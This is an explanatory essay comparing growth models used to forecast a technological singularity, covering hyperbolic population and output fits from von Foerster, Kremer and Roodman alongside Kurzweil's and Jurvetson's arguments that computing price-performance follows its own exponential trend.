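# Separating technological progress from population and GDP growth when forecasting the singularity

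## What is being forecast, and how exponential and hyperbolic growth differ

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that nobody living before it can predict life beyond it. Forecasters usually tie it to the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* traces the idea to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, which he called an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every person at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Vernor Vinge,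 a mathematician and science fiction writer, made "singularity" the standard word in a 1993 essay, and Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought it to a wide audience.

Forecasters date the singularity by extending a growth curve, but they disagree on which one. Some extend world population or gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Others extend the price-performance of computing, meaning the calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Population growth has been slowing since the 1960s and GWP grows no faster than it did fifteen years ago, but the amount of computing a dollar buys still grows by tens of per cent each year.

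If population, output and technology all drive one another, the slowdown in population and output growth is evidence against any forecast of a singularity. The slowdown may matter very little if computing follows a trend of its own, but the forecaster then has to explain why cheap computing should transform everything else.

### Two meanings of one word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. The function 1/(T − t) has one at t = T. Francis Heylighen, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity*, describes it as the point where mathematical modelling breaks down, much as a computer returns an error when asked to divide one by zero. If a fitted growth curve has a singularity in, say, 2040, the model must fail by then at the latest, because the real quantity will not become infinite.

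Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Only one of them, infinite progress in a finite time, is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and he says that few people, if any, think it plausible. The most common meanings are accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, and a horizon past which prediction fails. Kurzweil mainly uses the first, Good the second, and Vinge the third, although Vinge's essay mixes several.

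Kurzweil has been fairly clear that he does not mean a literal infinity. In an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out any growth fast enough to produce it. Vinge's position is less clear. Heylighen reads him as arguing that the doubling time of scientific knowledge, about 15 years, will shrink to zero, which would be a mathematical singularity. But Sandberg finds no quantitative model in Vinge's essay, and points out that the feedback it describes could make growth either reach infinity or merely accelerate, depending on the exact equation. Sandberg's reading seems safer, since it assumes less about an essay that contains no equations.

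Mathematical singularities appear mostly in the work of people who fit curves to population and output, from Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues in 1960 to Andrey Korotayev in the 2000s. Using these curves doesn't require believing that the population will become infinite. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted them to population, GDP and financial data, wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Sandberg defends this use by pointing out that Newton's and Einstein's equations of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists treat as limits of the theories rather than reasons to discard them. An absurd endpoint is therefore not enough reason to reject a model that fits the earlier data well, but that fit is little evidence of what will happen at the predicted date.

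### Three growth curves

The growth rate of a quantity x is its increase per year divided by its size, or x′/x. Exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in what happens to that rate over time.

Under exponential growth the rate is a constant, g:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt)

The doubling time is then constant too, at about 70 divided by the percentage rate. A bank account that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows at 3% doubles in about 23. Exponential growth can be slow, as it is in the bank account, although in everyday speech "exponential" tends to mean "very fast".

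Under double exponential growth the rate itself rises exponentially, from g₀ at the start to g₀ · e^(kt) after t years, which gives:

x(t) = x₀ · exp[(g₀/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

If a quantity's growth rate starts at 10% a year and doubles every twenty years, the rate reaches 20% after twenty years, 40% after forty and 320% after a century. The quantity becomes enormous but is still finite on any date.

Hyperbolic growth is different in kind. Its simplest form is:

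x(t) = C/(T − t)

In hyperbolic growth, x = C/(T − t), so x increases by C/(T − t)² per year, which is a growth rate of 1/(T − t). The quantity grows at 1% a year a century before T, 2% fifty years before, and 10% ten years before. The growth rate also equals x/C, so it rises in proportion to x. Each doubling takes half the remaining time. In the last century before T, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, and the next 12.5, and infinitely many fit inside the hundred years.

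Hyperbolic growth in x is easy to see by plotting 1/x against time, which gives a straight line sloping down to zero at date T. For world population, Heylighen's line reaches zero around 2035. Allen Downey, in *The World Population Singularity*, fitted the same formula to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 1950 and got T = 2100. The two dates differ by 65 years, though both come from fitting the same curve to roughly the same history. Heylighen warns that the date depends on the variable and the range of data the forecaster picks, and he does not think it makes much sense to argue over 2029 versus 2035.

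A single equation covers both the exponential and the hyperbolic case:

x′ = a · x^φ

Growth is exponential when φ = 1. If φ is above 1, x reaches infinity at a finite date, which is 1/((φ − 1) · r) years away when x is now growing at rate r. For something now growing at 3% a year, φ = 2 (the hyperbola above) puts the singularity 33 years away, while φ = 1.1 puts it 333 years away. Small differences in the exponent can therefore change the forecast date greatly, and exponents are hard to measure.

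Double exponential growth lies on the border between growth that stays finite and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec solved two nearly identical equations. The first, x′ = (1 + log x) · x, has the solution exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential that always stays finite. The second squares the logarithm, and its solution, exp(tan t), goes to infinity when t reaches about 1.57. It is hard to see how a forecaster could use any historical record to determine which equation the world follows.

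Sandberg makes a related complaint about Kurzweil's model. Kurzweil gets a double exponential because he assumes that the resources going into computing grow exponentially at a fixed rate, regardless of how knowledge grows. If growing knowledge also increased those resources, for example by making the economy richer, the same model would have a mathematical singularity. So whether the series are linked affects the shape of the curve as well as the date.

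### Where the series stand now

World population is about 8.3 billion. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) puts its expected growth this year at 0.83%, based on the United Nations' 2024 projections. The growth rate peaked at over 2% in 1963 and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026). The newest GWP figures, from the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October forecast, put growth at 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, as reported in Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) estimates that GWP per person grew by 2.5% in 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025.

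| Series | Latest growth rate | Doubling time at that rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 0.83% (2026, projected) | 84 years | Statistics Times |
| GWP | 3.1% (2026, forecast) | 23 years | Xinhua |
| GWP per person | 2.5% (2025) | 28 years | IMF |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 49% a year (2023–2025) | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

The table uses 2025 because the IMF's forecasts for 2026 seem inconsistent. In April it projected that GWP per person would grow by 2.7%, but its forecast of 3.1% for total output, with population growth of 0.83%, would leave only about 2.3% per person. The 2025 figures roughly add up. The 49% for price-performance is an average of uneven growth. Epoch AI found that price-performance was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The 90% confidence interval runs from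 36% to 66%, and even 36% is more than ten times the growth rate of GWP.

### A difference of rate and a difference of shape

World output and computing have both grown roughly exponentially in recent years, though people often say that only computing has. Exponential growth means growth at a steady percentage rate. World output grew by an average of 3.3% a year from 2008 to 2017, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), and by between 3.0% and 3.8% in every year from 2018 to 2025 except 2020 and 2021, the years of the pandemic slump and rebound. Computing has grown much faster. Over thirty years, growth of 3.1% a year multiplies a quantity by 2.5 and growth of 49% a year multiplies it by about 157,000, but neither takes it to infinity at any finite date.

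The IMF's figures also give a rough check on whether GWP is now following the simple hyperbola. If growth of 3.3% around 2012 were a point on that curve, T would lie some thirty years later, in about 2043, and by 2026 growth should have climbed to around 6%. It is about half that. (A curve with φ only slightly above 1 would pass the same check easily, since its growth rate would hardly have moved in so short a time.)

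The computer scientist and singularity sceptic Ed Felten argued in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that GDP has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but objected that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over longer periods. Population growth, for example, rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%.

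Christiano gave only order-of-magnitude figures in a blog comment, but he seems to be right. The economist Robin Hanson reached a compatible result from estimates of world product over the last two million years. According to Sandberg, Hanson's best fit has three successive modes of growth, for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Today's growth implies a doubling time of 23 years, much longer than the fitted 6.3. Estimates of Stone Age output are very rough, but no plausible error could explain the difference between 224,000 years and 23.

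Growth that speeds up over millennia need not be hyperbolic. In Hanson's account, the growth rate stays roughly constant within each era and then jumps, and he found that this sequence of exponentials fitted the data better than a hyperbola. A fitted hyperbola gives a date at which growth becomes infinite, whereas predicting the next jump in a sequence of exponentials requires a further assumption. One such assumption is Hanson's suggestion that each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, which would put the next transition somewhere in this century.

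Computing has grown along the same sort of curve as recent GWP, but at a far higher percentage rate. Its curve differs in shape from that of GWP over ten thousand years, because a steady exponential, however steep, has no date at which it must break down.

Four views compete to explain how these series fit together:

- On the linked view, more people produce more ideas, better technology raises output, and higher output supports more people, so that population, output and technology form one accelerating system with a mathematical singularity in its equations.
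- On the separate view, which is Kurzweil's, information technology improves by a feedback of its own, and forecasters should extrapolate it directly, whatever population and GWP are doing.
- On the research-effort view, every technology draws on the same pool of researchers and research money, and computing outpaces the rest of the economy because it has had more of that effort or has made better use of it.
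- On the last view no series is heading for a singularity, because curves that look exponential or hyperbolic turn out, given time, to be the early part of an S-shaped curve that levels off.

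## The linked view: population, output and technology drive one another

Anyone who models population, output and technology together has to explain how each affects the others. The simplest explanation concerns a world of farmers, and a few lines of algebra lead from it to a mathematical singularity.

### From inventions to a hyperbola

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, began with the land. He assumed that output Y depends on the level of technology A and the population L, while the amount of land stays fixed:

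Y = A · L^α

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. Since the land doesn't grow, doubling the population less than doubles the harvest, and output per person, A · L^(α−1), falls as population rises.

The next assumption is Thomas Malthus's. When people earn more than some customary income ȳ, population grows, and it keeps growing until crowding has pushed income back down to ȳ. Technology therefore sets how many people there can be:

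L = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer takes one third as a generous estimate of 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land. A 1% improvement in technology would then eventually support 3% more people at the same income per person. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this part of the argument across countries. They found, as Malthus would have expected, that before industrialisation better technology led to larger populations but not to noticeably richer ones.

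The last assumption is about inventors. Suppose each person has the same small chance of hitting on something useful, however many other people there are. Ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one farmer's use of a better plough design does not stop another from using it. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and everybody benefits from all of them. So the growth rate of technology is proportional to population:

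A′/A = b · L

where b measures how inventive the average person is. Population has to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so, writing k for b/(1−α):

L′/L = k · L, or dL/dt = k · L²

This is the φ = 2 equation from the previous section, and its solution is the hyperbola L = 1/(k(T − t)). The growth rate rises only because a larger population has more inventors. If technology improved by a fixed percentage each year regardless of population size, the same model would give exponential growth.

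The assumption that technology grows at a rate of exactly b · L is strong, but the curve can reach infinity without it. Kremer considers the case where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so its proportional effect shrinks as technology advances. The growth rate of population is then proportional to about L^(2/3), which makes φ about 1.67. Because φ is still above 1, the curve reaches infinity, but it takes 50% longer from the same starting growth rate.

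Kremer's model does not imply that populous countries should be the richest. Belgium, his example, is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere. The relevant population is everyone who can learn from one another, which over centuries has usually meant most of the world.

### A date for doomsday

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, fitted this curve long before Kremer gave it an economic basis. Their paper, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", appeared in Science in November 1960. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows population growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle, but von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature,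 and a bigger coalition may play better. They therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of population and estimated the exponent from the data.

The data were 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The .87 in the date corresponds to mid-November, although the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The method did not require the exponent to be close to 1, but it came out at 0.99, which almost exactly matches the simple hyperbola that Kremer later derived.

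Von Foerster and his colleagues also estimated how closely earlier forecasters could have predicted the date with the same formula. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110, and Napoleon within 30. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a popular essay on the subject, is more confident than those figures justify. It claims that even an ancient Egyptian economist's graph would have pointed to the early 21st century, give or take a century or two.

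"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" is partly a joke. It runs its population formula backwards to date the birth of Adam, when the population was one, to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. It assures readers that their great-great-grandchildren will not starve, because technology has always kept up with population. Instead, "They will be squeezed to death." It proposes a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, and adds that anyone sent into space to relieve the pressure could, unfortunately, not have a re-entry permit. The paper also seriously recommends cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or a little over two children per family.

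Some people took the joke seriously. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". Stuart Umpleby, who later wrote about the forecast, lists two batches of letters to *Science*, a published reply to critics and three cartoons by Walt Kelly. The forecast date passed last month, when about 8.3 billion people were alive.

### Kremer's million years

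Kremer extended the test back to 1 million BC, when perhaps 125,000 members of *Homo erectus* were alive. In his table, population grew by about 0.0003% a year at the start, 0.0045% after 10,000 BC, 0.25% after 1500, 0.58% after 1800 and 2% in the 1960s. He regressed the growth rate on the size of the population. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and the fitted line passed close to the origin, as the model implies. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he gave more weight to the long early periods, that share fell to 62%, but the slope hardly changed.

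Kremer's slope makes 1/k about 191 billion, close to the 179 billion in von Foerster's formula. Kremer also got similar results from three other sets of population estimates, and from Europe, China and India separately.

A regression of this kind cannot establish causation, since technology might have sped up independently of population and made population grow faster. Kremer calculated that for technology to produce the hyperbolic growth on its own, its growth rate would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level. Technology doubled between the Second World War and the time he was writing, so its growth rate should have risen about eightfold, but nothing close to that happened.

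His other answer is a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. People in these places started with similar technology and then had almost no contact with one another for more than ten thousand years. If more people means more inventions, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology.

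| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², c. 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0014 | 0 |

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, then Australia, with its hunter-gatherers, and then Tasmania. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and any means of making fire, and they had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect on technology, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order, which matches the order of their populations.

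The model predicts the ranking of the regions better than their actual population densities. Kremer chose the value of k that reproduces the Old World's density in 1500, and with that value the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. The same k is also about six times higher than his regression suggests. Large regions have other advantages too, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate, and four or five cases are too few to separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of having more inventors. The test is still better evidence for the link than any fitted curve, because there would be no reason to expect this ranking if technology advanced independently of population.

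Kremer did not expect population to become infinite. In the fuller version of his model, population takes time to respond to income. As technology speeds up, births can no longer keep pace, and income per person starts to rise slowly. Above a certain income, families choose to have fewer children, partly because parents' time has become more valuable. After this demographic transition, higher output no longer leads to more people. The model therefore includes an end to accelerating population growth, although Kremer added it some thirty years after population growth had peaked.

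Charles Jones later built a growth model of the same sequence in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999). Technology and population grew for thousands of years while living standards barely moved, and then consumption per person rose dramatically.

### Why one series may not be enough

If these quantities belong to one system, they should all reach infinity at the same time. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, looked for that shared date in world population and estimated world GDP since the year 0, and in several stock market indices, including a version of the Dow Jones that goes back to 1790.

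A plain power law fitted the acceleration but left the date uncertain. It gave 2078 for population and 2068 for the Dow, but the population data also fitted tolerably well with dates of 2030, 2040 or 2050. Johansen and Sornette then added a wave to the curve, with peaks that get closer together as T approaches. They had found such waves in materials about to break and in stock markets before a crash. With the wave included, the fit gave 2053 for the Dow and 2056 for population. To see how stable the population date was, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, dropping or adding a few points at either end, and got 2052 ± 10.

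The margin should probably be wider. It leaves out one of the eight versions, which stopped in 1970 and gave a clearly different answer. Another fit to population was nearly as good as the best one and gave a date of 2079. For the Dow, Johansen and Sornette discarded most of the candidate fits because the parameters fell outside a range taken largely from earlier work on crashes. For world GDP, they tried 2040, 2050 and 2060 instead of estimating a date, and found that each fitted quite satisfactorily. The common date therefore rests on world population and the American stock market, and the world GDP data are merely consistent with it.

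The theoretical part of the paper has aged better. Take a world with a constant population, where technology A and capital K (machines, buildings and tools) feed each other:

A′ = b · A^θ · K^β

K′ = a · A^(1−α) · K^α

If capital stays fixed, technology reaches infinity in finite time only when θ is above 1. Capital never does so while technology stays fixed, because α is below 1. When both can grow, the condition for a mathematical singularity becomes θ + β > 1. With θ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, for example, technology and capital reach infinity at the same date, though neither would if the other were fixed.

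This is probably the best argument for using a single model. A forecaster who studied technology on its own and measured θ at 0.7 would conclude that no singularity was possible, which would be correct for that equation but wrong for the economy. Sandberg makes the same criticism of Kurzweil's double exponential, which he says would become a mathematical singularity if knowledge also increased the resources for computing. But if θ and β add up to less than 1, linking the equations gives no explosion, and neither number is easy to measure.

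### From people to output

In Kremer's model, output matters because it feeds the people who invent new technology. But output can also pay for research directly. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (David Roodman, 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), bases the feedback on gross world product (GWP) instead of population, on the grounds that economic product better indicates a society's capacity to innovate. This version of the linked view can hold even if birth rates fall.

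Roodman illustrates the mechanism with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over the first generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Investment in the next generation is four times as large, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation, ninefold in the second and 49-fold in the third.

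Robert Solow's standard growth model from the 1950s avoids this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy can affect, which keeps long-run growth steady. Roodman found that once output can feed back into technology and all the other inputs, the economy either explodes in finite time or decays towards zero. Under broadly plausible assumptions it usually explodes, even if ideas are getting harder to find.

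He then fitted a single equation to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 each, in 1990 dollars), and by 2019 it was $73.6 trillion. To account for plagues, wars and lucky breaks, he used a stochastic model, in which random shocks hit the economy all the time and affect everything that follows. The equation lets growth accelerate as GWP rises but does not require it to.

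Ten thousand simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE varied widely, with the real path mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Their median explosion year was 1527. In simulations starting from GWP in 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that no explosion ever happens is 1 in 10⁶⁹ in the fitted model, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite GWP merely possible.

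That probability assumes that the equation is right, and Roodman's own checks give reasons to doubt it. He refitted the model to the data up to each point in turn and asked how unusual the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, so the industrial revolution was too abrupt for the model. (Hanson's sequence of separate growth modes would fit it more easily.) Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The curve Roodman draws through the data puts GWP at $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies a φ of about 1.56 and growth of about 6% in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate.

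Roodman does not believe in infinite GWP. Real inventions take time to spread, and a model that advances in finite steps produces huge numbers but never an infinite one. He also tried adding natural resources to the model, which sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up. In this version, the take-off comes about a thousand years earlier, but the growing economy then exhausts the resources and GWP collapses almost as fast as it rose.

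Both versions accelerate in much the same way before the take-off, so it is hard to choose between them using the historical record. Roodman concludes that the human economy is unstable and could spike, plunge or do both. He thinks artificial intelligence is the most plausible route to another economic explosion if the long pattern continues.

### Kurzweil's milestones on the same curve

Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of extrapolating technology by itself, but one of his own charts has the shape that the linked view predicts. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a plot of 27 milestones, from the first stars to the internet, with the time that passed between each and the next. Kurzweil took the list from the physicist Theodore Modis and described the acceleration as exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned the intervals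 upside down, so that a gap of 100 years became a rate of 0.01 milestones a year, and fitted a curve:

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

The curve is a hyperbola that fits almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999, and far better than an exponential. It gives a rate of about one milestone per century 200 years before 2029, one per millennium 2,000 years before, and one per billion years 2 billion years before. Korotayev repeated this with a list of 20 turning points by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov and got almost the same curve, with 2027 in place of 2029.

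Korotayev thinks the resemblance to von Foerster's curve is more than a coincidence. He cites Alexey Fomin's calculations that world population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 from each milestone to the next, and that the intervals between milestones shrank by about the same factor. The rate of milestones was therefore proportional to population. If each milestone multiplies technology by a similar factor, this gives Kremer's equation A′/A = b · L again.

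Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, object that Korotayev confuses a total with a rate. The hyperbola describes the number of people in the population data but the rate of new milestones in the milestone data, where the total number rises much more slowly. The distinction is correct, but Korotayev draws it himself in an appendix, and Fomin's calculation is an attempt to connect the two.

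The selection of events is a bigger problem. Korotayev admits that he had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their events. He changed his mind because they worked independently, from entirely different sources, and their very different lists follow the same curve.

This defence is weaker than it looks, because two people can share a habit without sharing a source. Most of us know more about recent history and divide it more finely. Suppose a compiler works backwards from the present, picking events that are each about twice as old as the last one picked. The gap after each event is then half its age, so the rate of milestones is 2/(now − t), regardless of what happened. Korotayev's formula is nearly the same, except that in place of "now" it has a date a few decades after Modis and Panov drew up their lists. Even that difference depends on the method, since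 Panov's own calculation from his list put the singularity in 2004, about when he published the list.

The intervals between major inventions surely have become shorter since the Stone Age, but lists of these inventions are poor evidence for the exact shape of the curve and almost no evidence for the date of a singularity. Bellina and colleagues instead counted US patents and found that the number has grown exponentially since about 1860, with no singularity in prospect. Patent counts don't depend on someone choosing which inventions to list, but patents vary enormously in importance, so the counts don't settle how fast technology itself has grown.

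Korotayev interprets the date, around 2029, as a turning point after which change slows down, not as an explosion. He thinks the slowdown began some decades ago.

### How far the ancient data can be trusted

World population figures for dates as early as 5000 BC are estimates. Kremer's main source, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, draws on Roman and Chinese censuses and similar records for the period after 200 BC, and on archaeology before that. In a defence of the early figures that Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones say they have not often "pulled numbers out of the sky."

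Population estimates are very uncertain even for periods with some records. Kremer's table has 170 million people in the year 1, while Johansen and Sornette give about 300 million for the same period. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million.

A defender of the linked view would not worry much about random errors in the population estimates. If an estimate is too low at one date, growth up to the next date will look too fast, so small populations will seem to grow quickly. Kremer points out that this works against his model. He adds that errors in the oldest growth rates are large in proportion but tiny in absolute terms. A rate estimated at 0.0003% a year might really have been 0.001%, but it cannot have been anywhere near 1%.

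Errors that all run in the same direction would be more damaging. Where there are no records, scholars have to rely on assumptions about how populations behave, and a curve fitted to their estimates may simply reproduce those assumptions. Kremer considered this possibility, but as far as he could tell, McEvedy and Jones assumed that population rose after a great change such as farming and then levelled off until the next one. That is a Malthusian model without the feedback from population to invention. Exponential interpolation between known dates would also bias the estimates against a hyperbola. This is a fair reply for the population figures.

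For most of the period covered, the hyperbola in gross world product (GWP) largely repeats the one in population, so it is not independent confirmation. DeLong's *Estimating World GDP* (1998) used Kremer's population figures. For incomes before 1820, DeLong tried two methods, one of which worked backwards from population growth by assuming a constant relationship between the two. In the version published by Equitable Growth, he warned that his estimates roughly agreed with those of other authorities but were not necessarily correct. Johansen and Sornette used DeLong's series, as did AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which reports that the growth rates of both population and output rise roughly in line with their size. Roodman's starting figure is also a population estimate multiplied by a subsistence income.

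Even if the figures are accurate, they also fit the curve less smoothly than the regressions suggest. In Kremer's table, population tripled from 50 million to 150 million between 1000 and 200 BC, or about 0.14% growth a year. From the year 1 to 800 it rose only from 170 million to 220 million, or about 0.03% a year. The later population was roughly twice as large but grew about a quarter as fast. Kremer attributes such episodes to shocks that average out over longer spans, and over ten thousand years they do. But with data this rough, a hyperbola, a series of exponentials and a few irregular bursts would all look much alike. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly concludes that accelerating growth is a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

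Much of the recent argument has been about the exponent φ. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the claim that growth rates rose with the size of the economy from the Neolithic until the 20th century, and usually takes this to mean that they rose in proportion to it (φ = 2). A commenter on Garfinkel's post objects that exact proportionality hardly matters, since any φ above 1 leads to a singularity, and estimates φ at about 1.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE. Both values do imply a singularity, but from the same current growth rate, it takes nearly twice as long to arrive with φ = 1.55 as with φ = 2.

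## The separate view: information technology follows its own trend

In Kremer's and Roodman's models, technology advances because there are more people to invent things or more money to pay them. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil instead argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, which they then use to design the next generation. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

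Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns applies only where progress makes further progress easier, so something can grow exponentially and still fall outside it. World population once grew by 2% a year, for example, but having more people does not by itself make the next child easier to have. On his account, slow population growth is therefore no reason to expect slow progress in computing. In a Q&A about his 2005 book, Kurzweil ties the singularity to the "continuing acceleration of information-based technologies".

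Kurzweil's 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* stated an earlier, broader version of the law. It covered every evolutionary process, on the grounds that each stage uses the more capable methods of the stage before. His chart of milestones from the first stars to the internet belongs to this version. The narrow version is much easier to test because we can measure calculations per second per dollar but have no unit for the progress of evolution.

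### A pace set outside the economy

Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist who has kept Kurzweil's chart of computing prices up to date, separates computing from the economy more sharply than Kurzweil does. Speaking at Stanford in *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), he said that the Great Depression, later recessions and both world wars had no meaningful effect on the trend. His blog post *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) describes humanity's capacity to compute as "exogenous to the economy", meaning that something outside the economy sets its pace.

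The chart shows the computing power that a dollar bought on the best machine of each period. That amount grew by a factor of 10²¹ in 128 years, or about 45% a year on average. Over that time, engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology eventually ran out of room for improvement, and another replaced it. According to *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years*, Intel lost the lead to Nvidia's graphics processors about 15 years ago, and chips built only for AI are now overtaking graphics processors. Jurvetson thinks businesses should plan for another twenty years of the same trend.

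This continuity is a good argument against expecting progress to stop when transistors can shrink no further, since the trend is older than the transistor. It is a weaker argument that the trend is independent of the economy, because the marks on the chart's vertical axis are a hundredfold apart and a delay of a year or two would hardly show.

Jurvetson also claims the reverse, that computing "is why we have economic growth". That can't be true in general, because world output was already growing fast in the late nineteenth century, when most office workers still added figures by hand. It could be true of recent growth, but that would leave open whether the economy also affects computing. Jurvetson himself once gave a reason to think it does, when he pointed out that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years, or growing by about 26% a year. A world economy that grows at 3%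 a year can pay for that only by spending an ever larger share of its output on chip factories.

### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil set out his model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the price-performance of computing, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that computing power in turn determines how fast knowledge grows:

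V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂ · W, which is ordinary exponential growth. These equations have no variable for the number of people, although the number of researchers needed to keep computing on its trend has risen a great deal.

Kurzweil thought that ordinary exponential growth was too slow to match the data. By his reckoning, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it, and every year by 2005. He therefore added N, the resources that the world spends on computing, and assumed that they grow exponentially:

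dW/dt = c₂ · N · V

N = c₃ · e^(c₄t)

Knowledge now follows a double exponential, in which W₀ is a constant that sets the scale:

W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t)]

All of the extra acceleration comes from N, which Kurzweil says grows because the economy does. Exponential economic growth increases the money available for computing, which he put at about a trillion dollars a year. If the economy stopped growing and computing kept the same share of it, N would be constant and the double exponential would become an ordinary one. So the best-known model of the separate view depends partly on economic growth.

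The link probably runs both ways, since Kurzweil also writes in the appendix that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow. His equation for N omits this effect, as Sandberg complained, and a numerical example shows how much it matters.

Suppose W and N both start at 1, and knowledge at first grows at 35% a year, compounded continuously. The cases below differ only in what happens to N.

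| Resources for computing (N) | W after 10 years | W after 20 years | W reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33 | 1,100 | Never |
| Growing 3% a year | 59 | 14,600 | Never |
| Proportional to W^0.1 | 74 | 169,000 | After 28.6 years |
| Proportional to W | – | – | After 2.9 years |

The bottom row is unrealistic because it requires spending on computing to double every time knowledge doubles. The row above it assumes that N is proportional to W^0.1, so ten times as much knowledge raises spending by only 26%, yet the curve still reaches infinity within three decades. After ten years, the curve is about 25% above Kurzweil's double exponential, but estimates of computing prices are too rough to detect that difference.

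In his appendix, Kurzweil considers the equation dW/dt = W^a and notes that any a above 1 produces a singularity, where W reaches infinity. He rejects it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and adds that the trends so far match a double exponential. Physical limits surely prevent knowledge from becoming infinite, but we can't infer from them which curve computing will follow over the next twenty years.

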